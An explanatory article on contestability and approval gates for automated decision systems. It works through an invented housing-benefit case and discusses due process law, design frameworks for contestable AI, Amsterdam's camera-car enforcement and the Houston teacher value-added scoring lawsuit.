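# Challenging automated decisions: contestability by design and multi-party approval for high-stakes uses

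## What are contestability and approval gates?

Contestability is the degree to which people can challenge a decision that affects them, themselves or through a representative, and get it changed. An approval gate is a point at which a process stops until named people or bodies approve its continuation. Both ideas predate computers. A tenant who appeals to a tribunal relies on contestability, and a firm that requires two signatures on a large cheque uses an approval gate. Both have drawn fresh attention because organisations now delegate much of their decision-making to automated decision systems. These are software systems whose output, such as a score, match, flag or ranking, makes or shapes a decision about a person. Courts use them in sentencing, employers in hiring, and lenders in judging loan applications.

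The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people. The developer, often a separate company, built the system.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose that Joan Pruitt, a part-time school cook, receives $900 a month in housing benefit from a city benefits office. Only people who earn less than $1,500 a month qualify. Joan earns $1,200 and declares it every month. The office uses software to compare these declarations with the wage records that employers file with the tax authority. In March, the school's payroll contractor files her pay for January to March as a single payment of $3,600. The software checks each month separately, finds $3,600 against a declared $1,200, and flags an overpayment of $900. The same night, it stops her April payment and sends her a notice that she owes $900 and has 30 days to request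 a review. Her payslips for the three months would show that she declared her earnings correctly.

Joan and the office are invented, but the stages are ordinary ones, and at nearly all of them somebody could object or withhold approval.

| Stage | What happens | Who could object or withhold approval |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The office decides to let the software stop payments | Managers, lawyers or an outside body could refuse or set conditions; recipients' groups could object, if anyone asks them |
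| Matching | The software compares a month of records | Nobody, in practice: Joan does not know that it is happening |
| Flag | The software marks Joan's file as overpaid | One or more caseworkers could have to confirm the flag before it takes effect |
| Warning | The office could write to Joan and wait for her answer (here it does not) | Joan could send her payslips while the payments continue |
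| Stop and letter | The April payment does not arrive | Joan could ask for a review |
| Internal review | Another official at the office looks again | That official could restore the payment |
| External review | A tribunal, ombudsman or court examines the case | That body could overturn the decision or send it back |
| Afterwards | The office goes on using the software | Auditors could trace a run of successful appeals to bunched payroll records and have the software suspended |

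The gate at adoption is a system approval, which a deployer passes once, before it puts a system to a given use. The gate at the flag is a case approval, which is needed for every output before anyone acts on it. At adoption, approvers ask whether this software, with these records and this rule, is fit to stop people's payments. Asking then what happens when an employer files late could have protected Joan and everybody else on the same payroll. A caseworker who checks the flag asks only whether Joan was overpaid. She can catch an oddity that nobody foresaw at adoption, but she must repeat the check for every flagged file. A system approval covers only the use it was given for, so an office that approved the software to choose which files a caseworker reads first has not approved it to stop payments.

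Human review means that a person with the information, time and authority to change a decision reconsiders it. An official who rereads the $3,600 figure, confirms that it exceeds $1,500 and closes the file has not carried out human review, because he has no new information. Neither has an official who reads the payslips and believes Joan but has no power to restore the money.

### Three meanings of contestability

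Writers on the subject agree that people should be able to challenge automated decisions. They disagree about which people, and when.

Contestability entered software design through a tool for professionals. Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), in *Designing contestability*, described an automated system that assesses and trains psychotherapists, and proposed contestability as a principle for any system that evaluates human behaviour. They worried that somebody might use the scores crudely against the therapists. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, list the four remedies they proposed: testing to raise accuracy, explanations and confidence scores that let a user trace an output, training for users, and continued monitoring for system-wide faults. A therapist in this setting is both the expert who uses the tool and the person it assesses. Later work on expert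 users mostly leaves out the second role. Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, argues that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability as a goal for software that supports clinical decisions, because it does more to keep health professionals actively engaged with the system. In this case the clinician contests the output, not the patient.

A separate line of work starts from the decision subject. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) distinguish "designing for contestability", which lets experts explore and correct a model, from "designing for contestation", which gives decision subjects the means to appeal. They argue that decision subjects may never need to use the software, and sometimes should not. Their model is Australian administrative law, under which a person affected by a government decision receives notice of it, can often request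 a statement of reasons, and can seek review from the agency and then from outside bodies. The terms are not settled, and *Conceptualising Contestability*, by the same researchers, uses "contestability" for the decision subject's side. It analyses 65 submissions to the Australian government's consultation on a proposed AI ethics framework that included contestability as a separate principle. Submitters disagreed about whether contestability was an end in itself or a means to fairness and accountability. They broadly agreed that it protects individuals, and most envisaged contesting automated decisions through the processes people already use for human ones. Most submissions came from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people in Joan's position want.

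Under the widest definition, a system is contestable if people can intervene throughout its life, during design and development as well as after a decision. Lyons and colleagues trace a version of this definition to Almada, who interprets the European right to contest automated decisions as a reason to involve a representative sample of stakeholders in design, and calls this approach "contestability by design". Other researchers have since developed the idea into lists of system features and development practices. Under this definition, a recipients' group that raises the payroll problem at adoption is already contesting the system, even though the system has not yet made a decision about anyone.

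If Joan's caseworker can override the flag, a deployer can truthfully call the software contestable under a definition meant for expert users, even if Joan has nobody to write to. Under a definition that starts from the people affected, the deployer could not call it contestable in that case.

Contestability can be confused with "recourse", which some computer scientists use to mean a person's ability to get a different output by changing something about themselves, such as their savings or debts. Lyons and colleagues note the criticism that this usage assumes the original decision was correct. In Joan's case, this kind of recourse would mean advising her to earn less than $1,500 a month, which she already does.

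### Why accuracy does not remove the need for challenge

People need a way to appeal automated decisions even when the software is nearly always right. A system that is right 99% of the time still gets 10,000 of every million decisions wrong.

Among people whose payments are stopped, the error rate is usually higher than 1%. Suppose the benefits office checks a million recipients, 20,000 of them (2%) have been overpaid, and the software is right about 99% of the overpaid and 99% of the rest. It correctly flags 19,800 people and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 980,000, or 9,800 people like Joan. The total is still 10,000 errors, but 9,800 of the 29,600 stopped payments, about one in three, are mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy, the wrong stops fall to 980, or roughly one in twenty, which is a large improvement but still leaves many people without rent money. These rates are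 made up, but the pattern appears whenever software searches a large population for something rare.

Accuracy also describes the batch as a whole, so the office can't use it to tell which of the 29,600 people are the 9,800. Somebody has to find out more about each case. Errors also don't fall at random. If bunched payroll records cause many of them, they will repeatedly affect employees of the same contractors.

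### What an appeal can do that a gate cannot, and the reverse

Appeals are worth having because of facts like Joan's payslips, which the office does not hold and the software could not have taken into account. An appeal is the usual way to get such facts to someone who can act on them.

However, an appeal comes late, because Joan has already lost April's money by the time she writes in. It also helps her only if she writes in. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's removal of their content and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others expected no reply. The proportions may not carry over to benefits, where people have more to lose, but a benefit recipient could easily have the same reasons for not appealing. A successful appeal also corrects only one case. Joan gets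 her $900, but the software still reads one month at a time, and the next cook gets the same letter. According to Lyons and colleagues, Australian administrative law leaves faults like this to bodies such as the Ombudsman, which can investigate a pattern of decisions. They suggest audits as the equivalent for software.

Approval gates have the opposite strengths. A caseworker who must confirm the flag acts before Joan loses anything, whether or not Joan would complain. But the caseworker works from the office's own file. Her screen shows $3,600 from the employer and $1,200 from Joan, and doesn't show which figure is right. If it also showed that the employer's entries for January and February are blank, she might suspect bunched pay, or she might equally suppose that Joan had taken a well-paid job in March. A second caseworker with the same screen would not have the payslips either.

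The warning stage in the table combines contestability with an approval gate. The office tells Joan what it proposes to do and hears from her before it can be approved. This takes time, and meanwhile the office keeps paying people who really were overpaid. American constitutional law has dealt with the question of how much of this delay and expense a government must accept since long before anyone automated the matching of wage records.

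### Due process and the three *Mathews* factors

Due process requires government to give people notice and a fair chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty, property or a benefit. Officials must tell them what they plan to do and why, and must listen to their answer while it can still affect the decision. A benefit that a statute grants to everyone who qualifies counts as property for this purpose.

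In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments was inadequate, even though three officials could have agreed to the cut-off before it took effect. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss the doubts with the recipient and then recommend termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the higher official agreed too, aid stopped at once, and a full hearing came only afterwards, with back pay for those who won. The Court required that recipients be able to put their case orally to the decision maker and confront adverse witnesses before the cut-off. Its decisive reason was that recipients were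 poor, so ending aid too early could take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits".

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge received benefits for chronic anxiety and a back condition. The state agency wrote to him that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He replied in writing, but the agency confirmed its finding, and the federal Social Security Administration accepted it and ended the payments. Eldridge argued that he should have had a *Goldberg*-type hearing before the payments ended. The Court disagreed, with two justices dissenting, and set out three factors that American courts weigh in deciding how much process is due.

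**The private interest at stake.** The Court thought that losing disability benefits was generally less grave than losing welfare because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, even though more than a year could pass between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing. Joan's benefit does depend on low income, so she is closer to the recipients in *Goldberg*, and back pay in the summer would not undo an eviction in May.

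**The risk of error and the value of further safeguards.** Eldridge's case turned mostly on doctors' reports, which the Court thought a decision maker could judge well enough on paper. The parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, 58.6% were reversed. As a share of all denials of benefits, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% after subtracting the errors that the agency had corrected at reconsideration, which typically took two months. The Court called such figures relevant but not controlling, partly because recipients could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal need not mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. Joan's case would raise the same dispute over which denominator to use. The office would quote its 1% error rate, and her lawyer would quote the one in three among stopped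 payments, which is closer to the Court's 12.2% measure. A letter asking for her payslips would cost little and would probably settle the matter. Because her dispute is about documents, the reasoning in *Mathews* gives her a better claim to a written exchange before the cut-off than to an oral hearing.

**The government's interest** includes the cost of extra procedures and of paying ineligible people in the meantime. If all 29,600 flagged recipients get $900 a month, giving one month's warning means paying about $17.8 million to people who were overpaid, though the office could recover some of it. Without the warning, the office withholds about $8.8 million from people who did nothing wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that money spent protecting the undeserving may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". It did not say how to weigh the two sums, and judges can reasonably differ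 about the balance.

The Court also wrote that due process rules depend on the risk of error across cases generally, so the one-in-three figure would matter more than what happened to Joan. Even so, the office's procedure looks weak beside the one Eldridge failed to overturn. Before his payments stopped, he received notice, reasons and a chance to reply, and a representative of his choice could see his whole file. The Court held that these protections were sufficient, but not that each was necessary. Joan had none of them, and she first learned of the problem from the letter about a payment the software had already stopped.

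The Constitution binds only government. If a private employer's software had docked Joan's wages through the same mistake, she would need a contract or a statute to give her the right to challenge it. One example is Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means.

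## How is a system designed so that a challenge can change its decision?

A legal right to contest a decision does little for Joan if the office's software cannot record her payslips and nobody there can restart her payment. The system has to be designed to allow both. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) searched academic papers from 2016 to 2021 for ways to make automated systems easier to challenge, and kept 19. Their paper, *Contestable AI by Design*, sorts the proposals into five features of a system and six practices for developing one. They did not test this framework, and many of the 19 papers include no empirical test either. The framework is most useful as a list of things a system might be missing.

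### Five features

Safeguards that developers build into the software limit what it can do by itself, and they protect people who never complain. In one version, every decision also goes through a second automated system that the deployer does not control, and a person reviews the case if the two results differ. A recipients' association, for example, could run a check that averages pay over three months. It would divide Joan's $3,600 by three, get $1,200, and contradict the office's flag before the April payment stopped. An outside system can catch errors that come from the deployer's assumptions, which the deployer's staff are badly placed to notice. A system built on the same assumptions, which also looked at one month at a time, would produce the same flag.

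Interactive controls let users change a system's output or its inputs. Caseworkers are the main users, though a deployer can give some controls to decision subjects too. Without these controls, someone may see a mistake but have no way to act on it in the software. A caseworker might have a button that cancels the flag. If the office doesn't want to allow that, Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting users add context to the data instead. In Joan's case, a field for "months covered by this payment" would be enough.

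Explanations are mainly for decision subjects, who otherwise cannot tell which part of a decision to dispute. One way to build explanation into the software is a "sandbox", in which people change the inputs and see how the output changes. If Joan entered $1,200 for each of the three months, the flag would disappear, and she would know that she and the office disagreed about dates. The office could offer a sandbox without publishing its rules.

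Intervention requests are appeals, which Joan can make herself or through a lawyer or advice charity. They give the office facts it doesn't hold. Under the framework, each appeal should get genuine human review. Alfrink and colleagues warn that appeals shift the work of finding errors onto the people the errors hurt. They suggest remedies including representatives, group appeals, and live conversations with the decision maker. They also suggest publicising individual appeals, which might let Joan discover that other people on her contractor's payroll had received the same letter.

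Tools for scrutiny let regulators, campaign groups and decision subjects examine the whole system. They would use documents on the system's data and performance, how its developers built it, what staff do with its output and how it affects particular groups. These tools help with errors that look like bad luck in any single case, such as bunched pay. A deployer with a legitimate reason for secrecy can disclose the sensitive parts to a trusted intermediary.

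### Checking one decision without opening the model

Joan's office compares two numbers, but many deployers use machine-learning models that even their developers struggle to explain. *Contestable Black Boxes*, a 2020 paper by Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Dignum and Michael, proposes a way to contest decisions from such systems. As Alfrink and colleagues summarise it, the deployer writes down in advance the norms its decisions must satisfy, and keeps versions and records thorough enough to reproduce any decision. When somebody contests a decision, a checker can compare it with the norms, and the explanation concerns the organisation's decision rules more than the model's calculations.

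Suppose the benefits office had adopted three norms: it counts pay in the months people earned it, it asks the recipient before acting on a wage record with blank months, and it writes to the recipient before it stops a payment. A checker would need only Joan's file to see that the office broke all three. The check would be the same even if the software were a neural network with a billion parameters.

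However, a check like this finds only breaches of written norms. If the city's regulations count income in the month it arrives, the flag complies with them, and Joan's objection is to the regulations themselves. The check also does not detect false inputs. If the contractor had entered another employee's pay under Joan's name, the decision could comply with every norm and still be wrong.

### Six practices, and Almada's case for early involvement

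The practices in the framework are mostly work for developers, although some depend on the deployer or on outside bodies.

| Practice | What people do | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before development | Assess likely effects, decide who can contest what and who must answer, and make an appeal route a condition of accepting the system | The office buys software first and thinks about complaints later |
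| "Agonistic" development, which makes room for open disagreement | Affected people argue with developers about the data and rules | One group's assumptions go into the system unexamined |
| Quality assurance during development | Test with different data and with the system's future users, and leave time for repairs | Problems surface only after the system has harmed someone |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Monitor results for individuals and groups, and use corrections and appeals as signals | The same error keeps coming back |
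| Risk mitigation | Teach caseworkers and recipients what the system can and cannot do | People misread its output |
| Third-party oversight | Public agencies and civil society groups examine the system throughout its life | The deployer is the only judge of its own system |

Certification is one of the safeguards before development, but Alfrink and colleagues are lukewarm about it. Certification is usually voluntary, issuers struggle to enforce it, and there is little evidence that it increases decision subjects' trust.

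The argument for involving affected people during design comes largely from *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019). Almada argues that a right to have a person step in after the decision has weaknesses, because it is unclear which decisions the right covers, decision subjects may lack the information they need to use it, and the person who steps in may have biases of their own. Choices that affect the outcome are also made well before any individual decision. Somebody at Joan's office, or at its supplier, decided that the software would read one month at a time. When Joan appeals, she can ask for an exception but has little chance of getting that choice reconsidered. Almada concludes that contestability has to be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. Where developers cannot directly reach the people affected, organisations that represent them can take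 part.

In Joan's case, Almada's remedy would have worked with little effort, because any payroll clerk knows that some employers file late. But participants can raise only the problems they foresee, and developers can ignore what they say. Alfrink and colleagues cite a warning that one-off consultations can turn into "participation theater", and they recommend methods that make differences in power visible. Early involvement can reduce the number of appeals, but Joan would still need a way to appeal.

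### Why human intervention is not yet a contest

Suppose the office responds to Joan's appeal only by having an official recheck the file. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that this would not let her contest the decision. He is writing about European law, which would not protect Joan in the United States, but the argument applies equally to design. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions three separate safeguards: the rights to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision. If contesting meant only asking for a person, the third safeguard would add nothing to the first and would become what Sarra calls a "paper right".

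Treating the right to human intervention and the right to contest as the same also produces a paradox. If a decision subject asks for human intervention and a person confirms the decision, it is no longer fully automated, so the deployer could argue that she has lost the right to contest it. If she contests it without asking for a person, the deployer might in some circumstances lawfully settle the dispute by another automated procedure. She could contest that result too, and so on until she asked for a person and lost the right to contest. Sarra avoids this by ranking the safeguards. Contesting is the strongest and includes the weaker ones, and someone who uses a weaker one first keeps the right to contest.

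To work out what it contains, he goes back to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the step in a lawsuit at which the parties called on witnesses to fix exactly what they were disputing. He draws three requirements from this history: each side must be able to answer the other's arguments, each must be able to bring evidence, and whoever decides must stand at an equal distance from both. The official who rechecks Joan's file may be well qualified and have full power to reverse the stop, but if she never asks Joan anything, her review is human intervention without a contest.

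Sarra acknowledges that neither the regulation's preamble nor the official guidelines spell out what the right to contest contains, so a court could read it more narrowly than he does. His argument is strongest when the person affected by the decision has the facts that would settle the dispute. A dispute over whether the software added up a column correctly could be settled by a recheck without that person's input.

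### An appeal channel for the benefits office

The office could meet Sarra's requirements in several ways. The design below is one of them, and its figures, like Joan, are invented.

It begins with the decision record. Alfrink and colleagues say that records should preserve the inputs, the state of the model and the decision rules at the moment of the decision. For Joan's case, the record might look like this:

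| Field | Entry | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Employer's figures: January blank, February blank, March $3,600, filed by the payroll contractor on 28 March. Joan's figures: $1,200 for each month | Puts the two blanks beside the triple payment, and identifies whom to ask |
| Model version | Matching rule 4.2, in use since 1 February | Allows the office to rerun the decision and to find others made in the same way |
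| Threshold | $1,500, applied to each month separately | Separates a wrong figure from a wrong rule |
| Reasons | March pay above the limit and above the declared amount | Gives Joan a definite claim to answer |
| Action | Payment stopped and letter sent, 28 March | Makes it obvious that the stop did not wait for a reply |
| Reviewer | None at the time of the stop; later, who reviewed the case, what new evidence they had and what they decided | Makes it possible to tell a real review from a formality |

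**Suspending the stop.** In the new design, the office sends the letter before it stops payments, and it must decide for how many people to suspend the stop. Suspending it for a month for everyone flagged would cost the $17.8 million in overpayments already mentioned, so the office could do this only for people who ask for a review. Suppose that 70% of the 9,800 wrongly flagged people ask in time, and so do 20% of the 19,800 who were overpaid. The month's payments to overpaid people fall to about $3.6 million, but 2,940 people who did nothing wrong don't ask, and they lose about $2.6 million in total. Some of them will have been unable to read the letter or will have given up on the office. A reasonable compromise is to suspend the stop automatically when the record contains a warning sign, such as blank months, and on request in all other cases. The office can recover the money from people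 who lose their review, but if it added a penalty, people with good cases might be afraid to ask.

A reviewer who had no part in the original flag takes the case, with the power to restore the payment and to ask the payroll contractor for dates. She phones Joan, or the advice worker Joan has chosen to speak for her, explains what the employer filed and asks for the payslips. If the reviewer upholds the flag, she writes down which of Joan's arguments she rejected and why, so that a tribunal can examine her reasons. Whether reviewers with these powers correct errors is a separate, empirical question.

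Joan has 30 days to reply, and the reviewer has another 14 to decide. No more than two payment dates can fall within those 44 days, so waiting puts at most $1,800 per person at risk. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the flag lapses and the payments continue, although the office may raise it again with new evidence. Where payments have already stopped, the same default would restart them, because otherwise the office would save money by delaying.

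The reviewer clears Joan and records the cause as "several months' pay filed as one payment", so the office can look for other people with the same problem. It searches its decision records for blank months followed by a large payment, starting with the same contractor, and finds 310 more recipients. It restores their payments while it checks the dates, and cancels any debt that turns out to be false, including debts that people have already repaid. If it had waited for appeals and the same 70% had appealed, 93 of them would still have false debts. The search works only because the records include the blank months and the contractor's name, rather than just "overpaid, $900".

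The outcomes of challenges also have to reach people who can change the system. The office could set a rule that ten reversals for the same cause in a month suspend all automatic stops of that kind until the developer and a policy official have both answered in writing. Both need to answer because the fault may lie in a regulation that the software applies correctly. The office should also check a random sample of the flags that nobody contested, because learning only from appeals would mainly fix the errors that affect people who appeal.

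### Can contestability be measured?

In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) propose a score from 0 to 1 for how contestable a system is. An evaluator fills in a questionnaire that awards points for eight properties, and the score is a weighted sum of the fraction of available points the system earns for each property. The researchers themselves scored three unnamed example systems: software that helps radiologists read chest X-rays, a bank's automated loan decisions, and a news site's recommendations.

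| Property | Weight | X-rays | Loans | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
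| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Published total | | 0.551 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the rows | | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.376 |

The published totals for loans and news are lower than the sums of their rows, so those two figures are unreliable. Correcting them doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking is odd. The X-ray software comes first even though patients have no formal way to appeal and only clinicians can challenge its output. Loan applicants can appeal, yet the bank gets the same single point for openness, although the questionnaire's wording gives two points to a system that end users can contest. With the second point, the loan system would score 0.573 and rank above the X-ray software.

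The weights are a bigger problem. Explainability counts for 0.30, slightly more than openness, auditing and ease of contestation combined. A system that accepted no challenges and never corrected a decision would get nothing for openness, ease or adaptivity, but with full marks elsewhere it would score 0.71, more than any of the three examples. Moreira and colleagues say that the assessments are subjective and that other evaluators may add properties or choose different weights within the same order of priority. The paper's formal definition of contestability is more demanding because it includes the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often, which the questionnaire score leaves out. But a high success rate may mean that the appeals are fair or that the original decisions are bad.

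The questionnaire is more useful than the total score. Its ten yes-or-no questions about how easily people can contest a decision include whether appeals are free and have a timetable, whether people hear about progress, and whether the deployer promises not to retaliate and publishes past results. Joan's office could go through the questions in an afternoon and find out what it lacks.

### What Amsterdam's civil servants expected to go wrong

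*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated parking enforcement system in Amsterdam in which a person approves each fine and drivers can appeal. Cars with cameras drive around the city and check number plates against a national parking register. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, a contractor's inspector looks at four photographs, checks the plate and considers whether the car was, for instance, unloading. In doubtful cases, a colleague goes to the location by scooter. A driver who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal on a website that displays the photographs.

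To find out what would stand in the way of a more contestable system, the researchers worked with a filmmaker on a video of about two minutes. It shows an imaginary version of the cars that finds rubbish in the streets. People avoid public spaces because they feel watched, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its model goes out of date. Citizens get an explanation, contact the city, argue their case with an official and agree on what to do. The city then labels the cars with their purpose, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and updates the model. The researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and interviewed each one between May and September 2022. They grouped the obstacles the civil servants named into 13 challenges under three themes.

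Some of the obstacles involved citizens, who may not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision and see only its effect on themselves. Several officials mentioned "reporting inequality", in which affluent neighbourhoods report more litter and so get better service than is fair. A system that responds to complaints could strengthen this pattern. The officials also said that it is hard to get a representative group to take part in consultations, which complicates Almada's proposal.

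Other problems concerned democratic control. The elected politicians who commission systems often lack the knowledge to debate them, and the developers who have that knowledge don't answer to voters. When a new council changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the software that carries it out.

The remaining obstacles are organisational. Complaints reach the city but get lost between departments. Staff can report faults through a system connected to software development, but citizens cannot do so directly. Supplier contracts typically last three years, so the city may have to wait for the next tender to add a newly discovered requirement. If Joan's office had bought its software on such terms, it might know about the payroll fault for two years before it could make the supplier fix it. Money and time are also short, and a face-to-face conversation in every case would often take too much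 labour, which is a practical objection to Sarra's standard. One official compared the problem to freedom of information requests, where the staff responsible were two years behind.

The 17 officials gave their first impressions of a short video. Ten of them worked in urban innovation and research, mostly on pilot projects, and the researchers interviewed no citizens. The findings are good evidence of what officials in a comparatively well-prepared city worry about, but weaker evidence of how often each problem occurs.

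### Do official channels absorb dissent?

An appeal channel can help a bad system survive, because the people who complain get their money back and stop complaining, the others never write in, and the office can point to the channel when anyone criticises the software. Some of the Amsterdam interviews support this worry. The city's legal staff phone people who have started an appeal to make them feel heard, look for another solution and offer them the chance to withdraw. Some of the city's online appeal sites exist partly to keep people out of formal proceedings. One official complained that the city treats objectors as difficult citizens, when ten complaints about the same thing ought to make it look for a fault.

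If a phone call settles the matter, Joan gets her rent money sooner, but her withdrawn appeal produces no ruling that could help the next cook. If the office counts only the appeals it decides, her case is also missing from its figures.

Alfrink and colleagues acknowledged in the 2022 framework that designers could use dispute procedures as cover for negligence. They would therefore require designers to account for every decision that led to a dispute, which requires a traceable record. The record would show who chose to read Joan's pay one month at a time, but nobody would have to change that choice. Their camera-car study maps five "loops" through which citizens can influence a public system. People use three of them to contest individual decisions, the development of the software, and policy. The other two carry the accumulated appeals back to developers and policymakers. The researchers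 found that Amsterdam concentrated on individual appeals and participation in development, and they urged cities to work on the loops it neglected.

For Joan's office, this means that a settled or withdrawn case must count towards the ten reversals that suspend automatic stops, and that an outside body must be able to see the count. Recipients' groups could then use the office's own figures to press for change, which they could not do if the office had no appeals channel. None of this research measured whether appeals led a deployer to change its system, so the reply to the objection remains a design proposal. An office could test the proposal by tracking the causes of its own reversals. If bunched pay is still among the most common causes a year after Joan's appeal, the office is receiving complaints without fixing their cause.

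## What does a person need to be told before they can challenge a decision?

Joan learns from the letter about her April payment that she owes $900 and has 30 days to request a review. She does not learn that software stopped the payment, that it relied on a wage record, or that the record has two blank months. Even the best appeal channel would do little for her if she could write only that she disagreed.

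Before a person can challenge an automated decision, she needs notice, access to her data, an explanation and a justification. Notice means she knows that software took part in the decision. Access means she can see what data the office that made the decision holds about her. An explanation describes how the software got from those data to its output, and a justification gives the office's reason for thinking that the output warrants the decision.

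| What Joan needs | What it would be in her case | What she could then argue |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Software flagged her file and stopped the payment, and nobody checked it | A person should look at the file, and other recipients should look at their letters |
| Data | The payroll contractor reported nothing for January or February and $3,600 for March | The $3,600 is three months' pay, and her payslips prove it |
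| Explanation | The software compares each month's pay with the $1,500 limit and with what she declared | The method is wrong even if the figures are right, because she averaged $1,200 |
| Justification | The office treats a large entry for March as proof that she earned the money in March | The entry shows when the contractor filed the pay, and the limit applies to when she earned it |

Explanation and justification are different, though people often confuse them because both answer the question "why?" If the office published every line of its matching code, Joan would know why the software flagged her, but not why the office thinks a flag is enough to stop someone's rent money. She might also ask why it has stopped April's payment as well as billing her for March, since even if she had earned $3,600 in March, she would have lost her right only to March's benefit.

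Notice is the easiest of the four to give, yet people often don't get it. Universiteit Leiden has published a guide for Dutch residents who want to find out whether their municipality has profiled them, which they would not need if they had been properly notified. The guide has separate instructions for people with a decision letter, an appointment, or neither.

Some deployers may be unable to give notice because they don't know which decisions their software automates. In October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority reported on debt collectors that use AI to estimate whether they will recover a debt. According to ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*, the authority saw a real chance that agencies were taking fully automated decisions without realising it. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), which gives the number of agencies as 29, went further,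 reporting that some decisions had turned out to be fully automated. The collectors' trade association said it could not yet judge whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

A person may also see less of the data than the decision-maker does. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes an online job assessment in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate does. In its view, it is difficult, if not impossible, for candidates to defend themselves against results they cannot see.

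### A bad notice and a good one

Here is a bad notice for Joan's case:

> INCOME DISCREPANCY (CODE W-07). Our records indicate that you may owe $900. Your housing benefit has stopped. You have 30 days to request a review.

The code means nothing to her, and "may" leaves it unclear whether the office has made up its mind. She has no reason to think of sending payslips. A better notice would go out before the office stopped anything:

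> On 28 March, our software flagged your March housing benefit of $900 as an overpayment. Nobody has checked the flag yet, and we will keep paying you while we check it. Your school's payroll contractor reported no pay for January or February and $3,600 for March. You declared $1,200 for each month. The software looks at one month at a time, and it flagged March because $3,600 is above the $1,500 limit and above what you declared. You do not qualify for a month in which you earned $1,500 or more, but we count pay in the month you earned it. If the $3,600 also covers January and February, you owe nothing. Payslips for the three months would show this. You have until 27 April to reply by phone, by post or at our office, and somebody else can reply for you. A reviewer who had no part in the flag will speak to you and decide within 14 days. She can cancel the flag. If she upholds it, she will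 give you written reasons and you can appeal to the tribunal.

This is still an ordinary letter, but the office can write it only if it kept the two blank months in its decision record. The sentence about January and February is the most useful part because it directs Joan to the one fact she knows and the office does not. Somebody who was overpaid could read the same sentence and claim that their pay was bunched, but they would have to produce the payslips.

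### The Houston teachers who could not check their scores

Joan's office has the information she needs and could send it to her. In Houston, Texas, however, the school district rated teachers with scores that neither the teachers nor the district could check, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District appraised teachers on instructional practice, professional expectations and student performance. Student performance made up half of the appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. Where there were enough test results, the district measured student performance with EVAAS, a "value-added" system that the software company SAS developed to estimate a teacher's effect on test scores.

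In outline, the system compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The result, the Teacher Gain Index, determined which of five ratings the teacher received, with boundaries at −2, −1, 1 and 2. If a teacher's students grew 3 points less than average, a standard error of 1.51 would give her an index of −1.99 and a rating of "below", while a standard error of 1.49 would give her an index of −2.01 and the lowest rating, "well below". The teachers' expert wrote that there was no meaningful difference between those two index values.

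The school board counted teachers with scores of −2 or lower as ineffective, and the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers. The district also added low value-added growth to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. It reported that 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of its ineffective teachers left in the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

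Teachers were told that the district used the system. They also received a general description of the method and a list of the students it linked to them, with the share of each student's teaching that it credited to them. SAS kept the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not verify or audit the scores, and it admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

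The district also would not promptly correct a wrong score. It told teachers that changing one teacher's information would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

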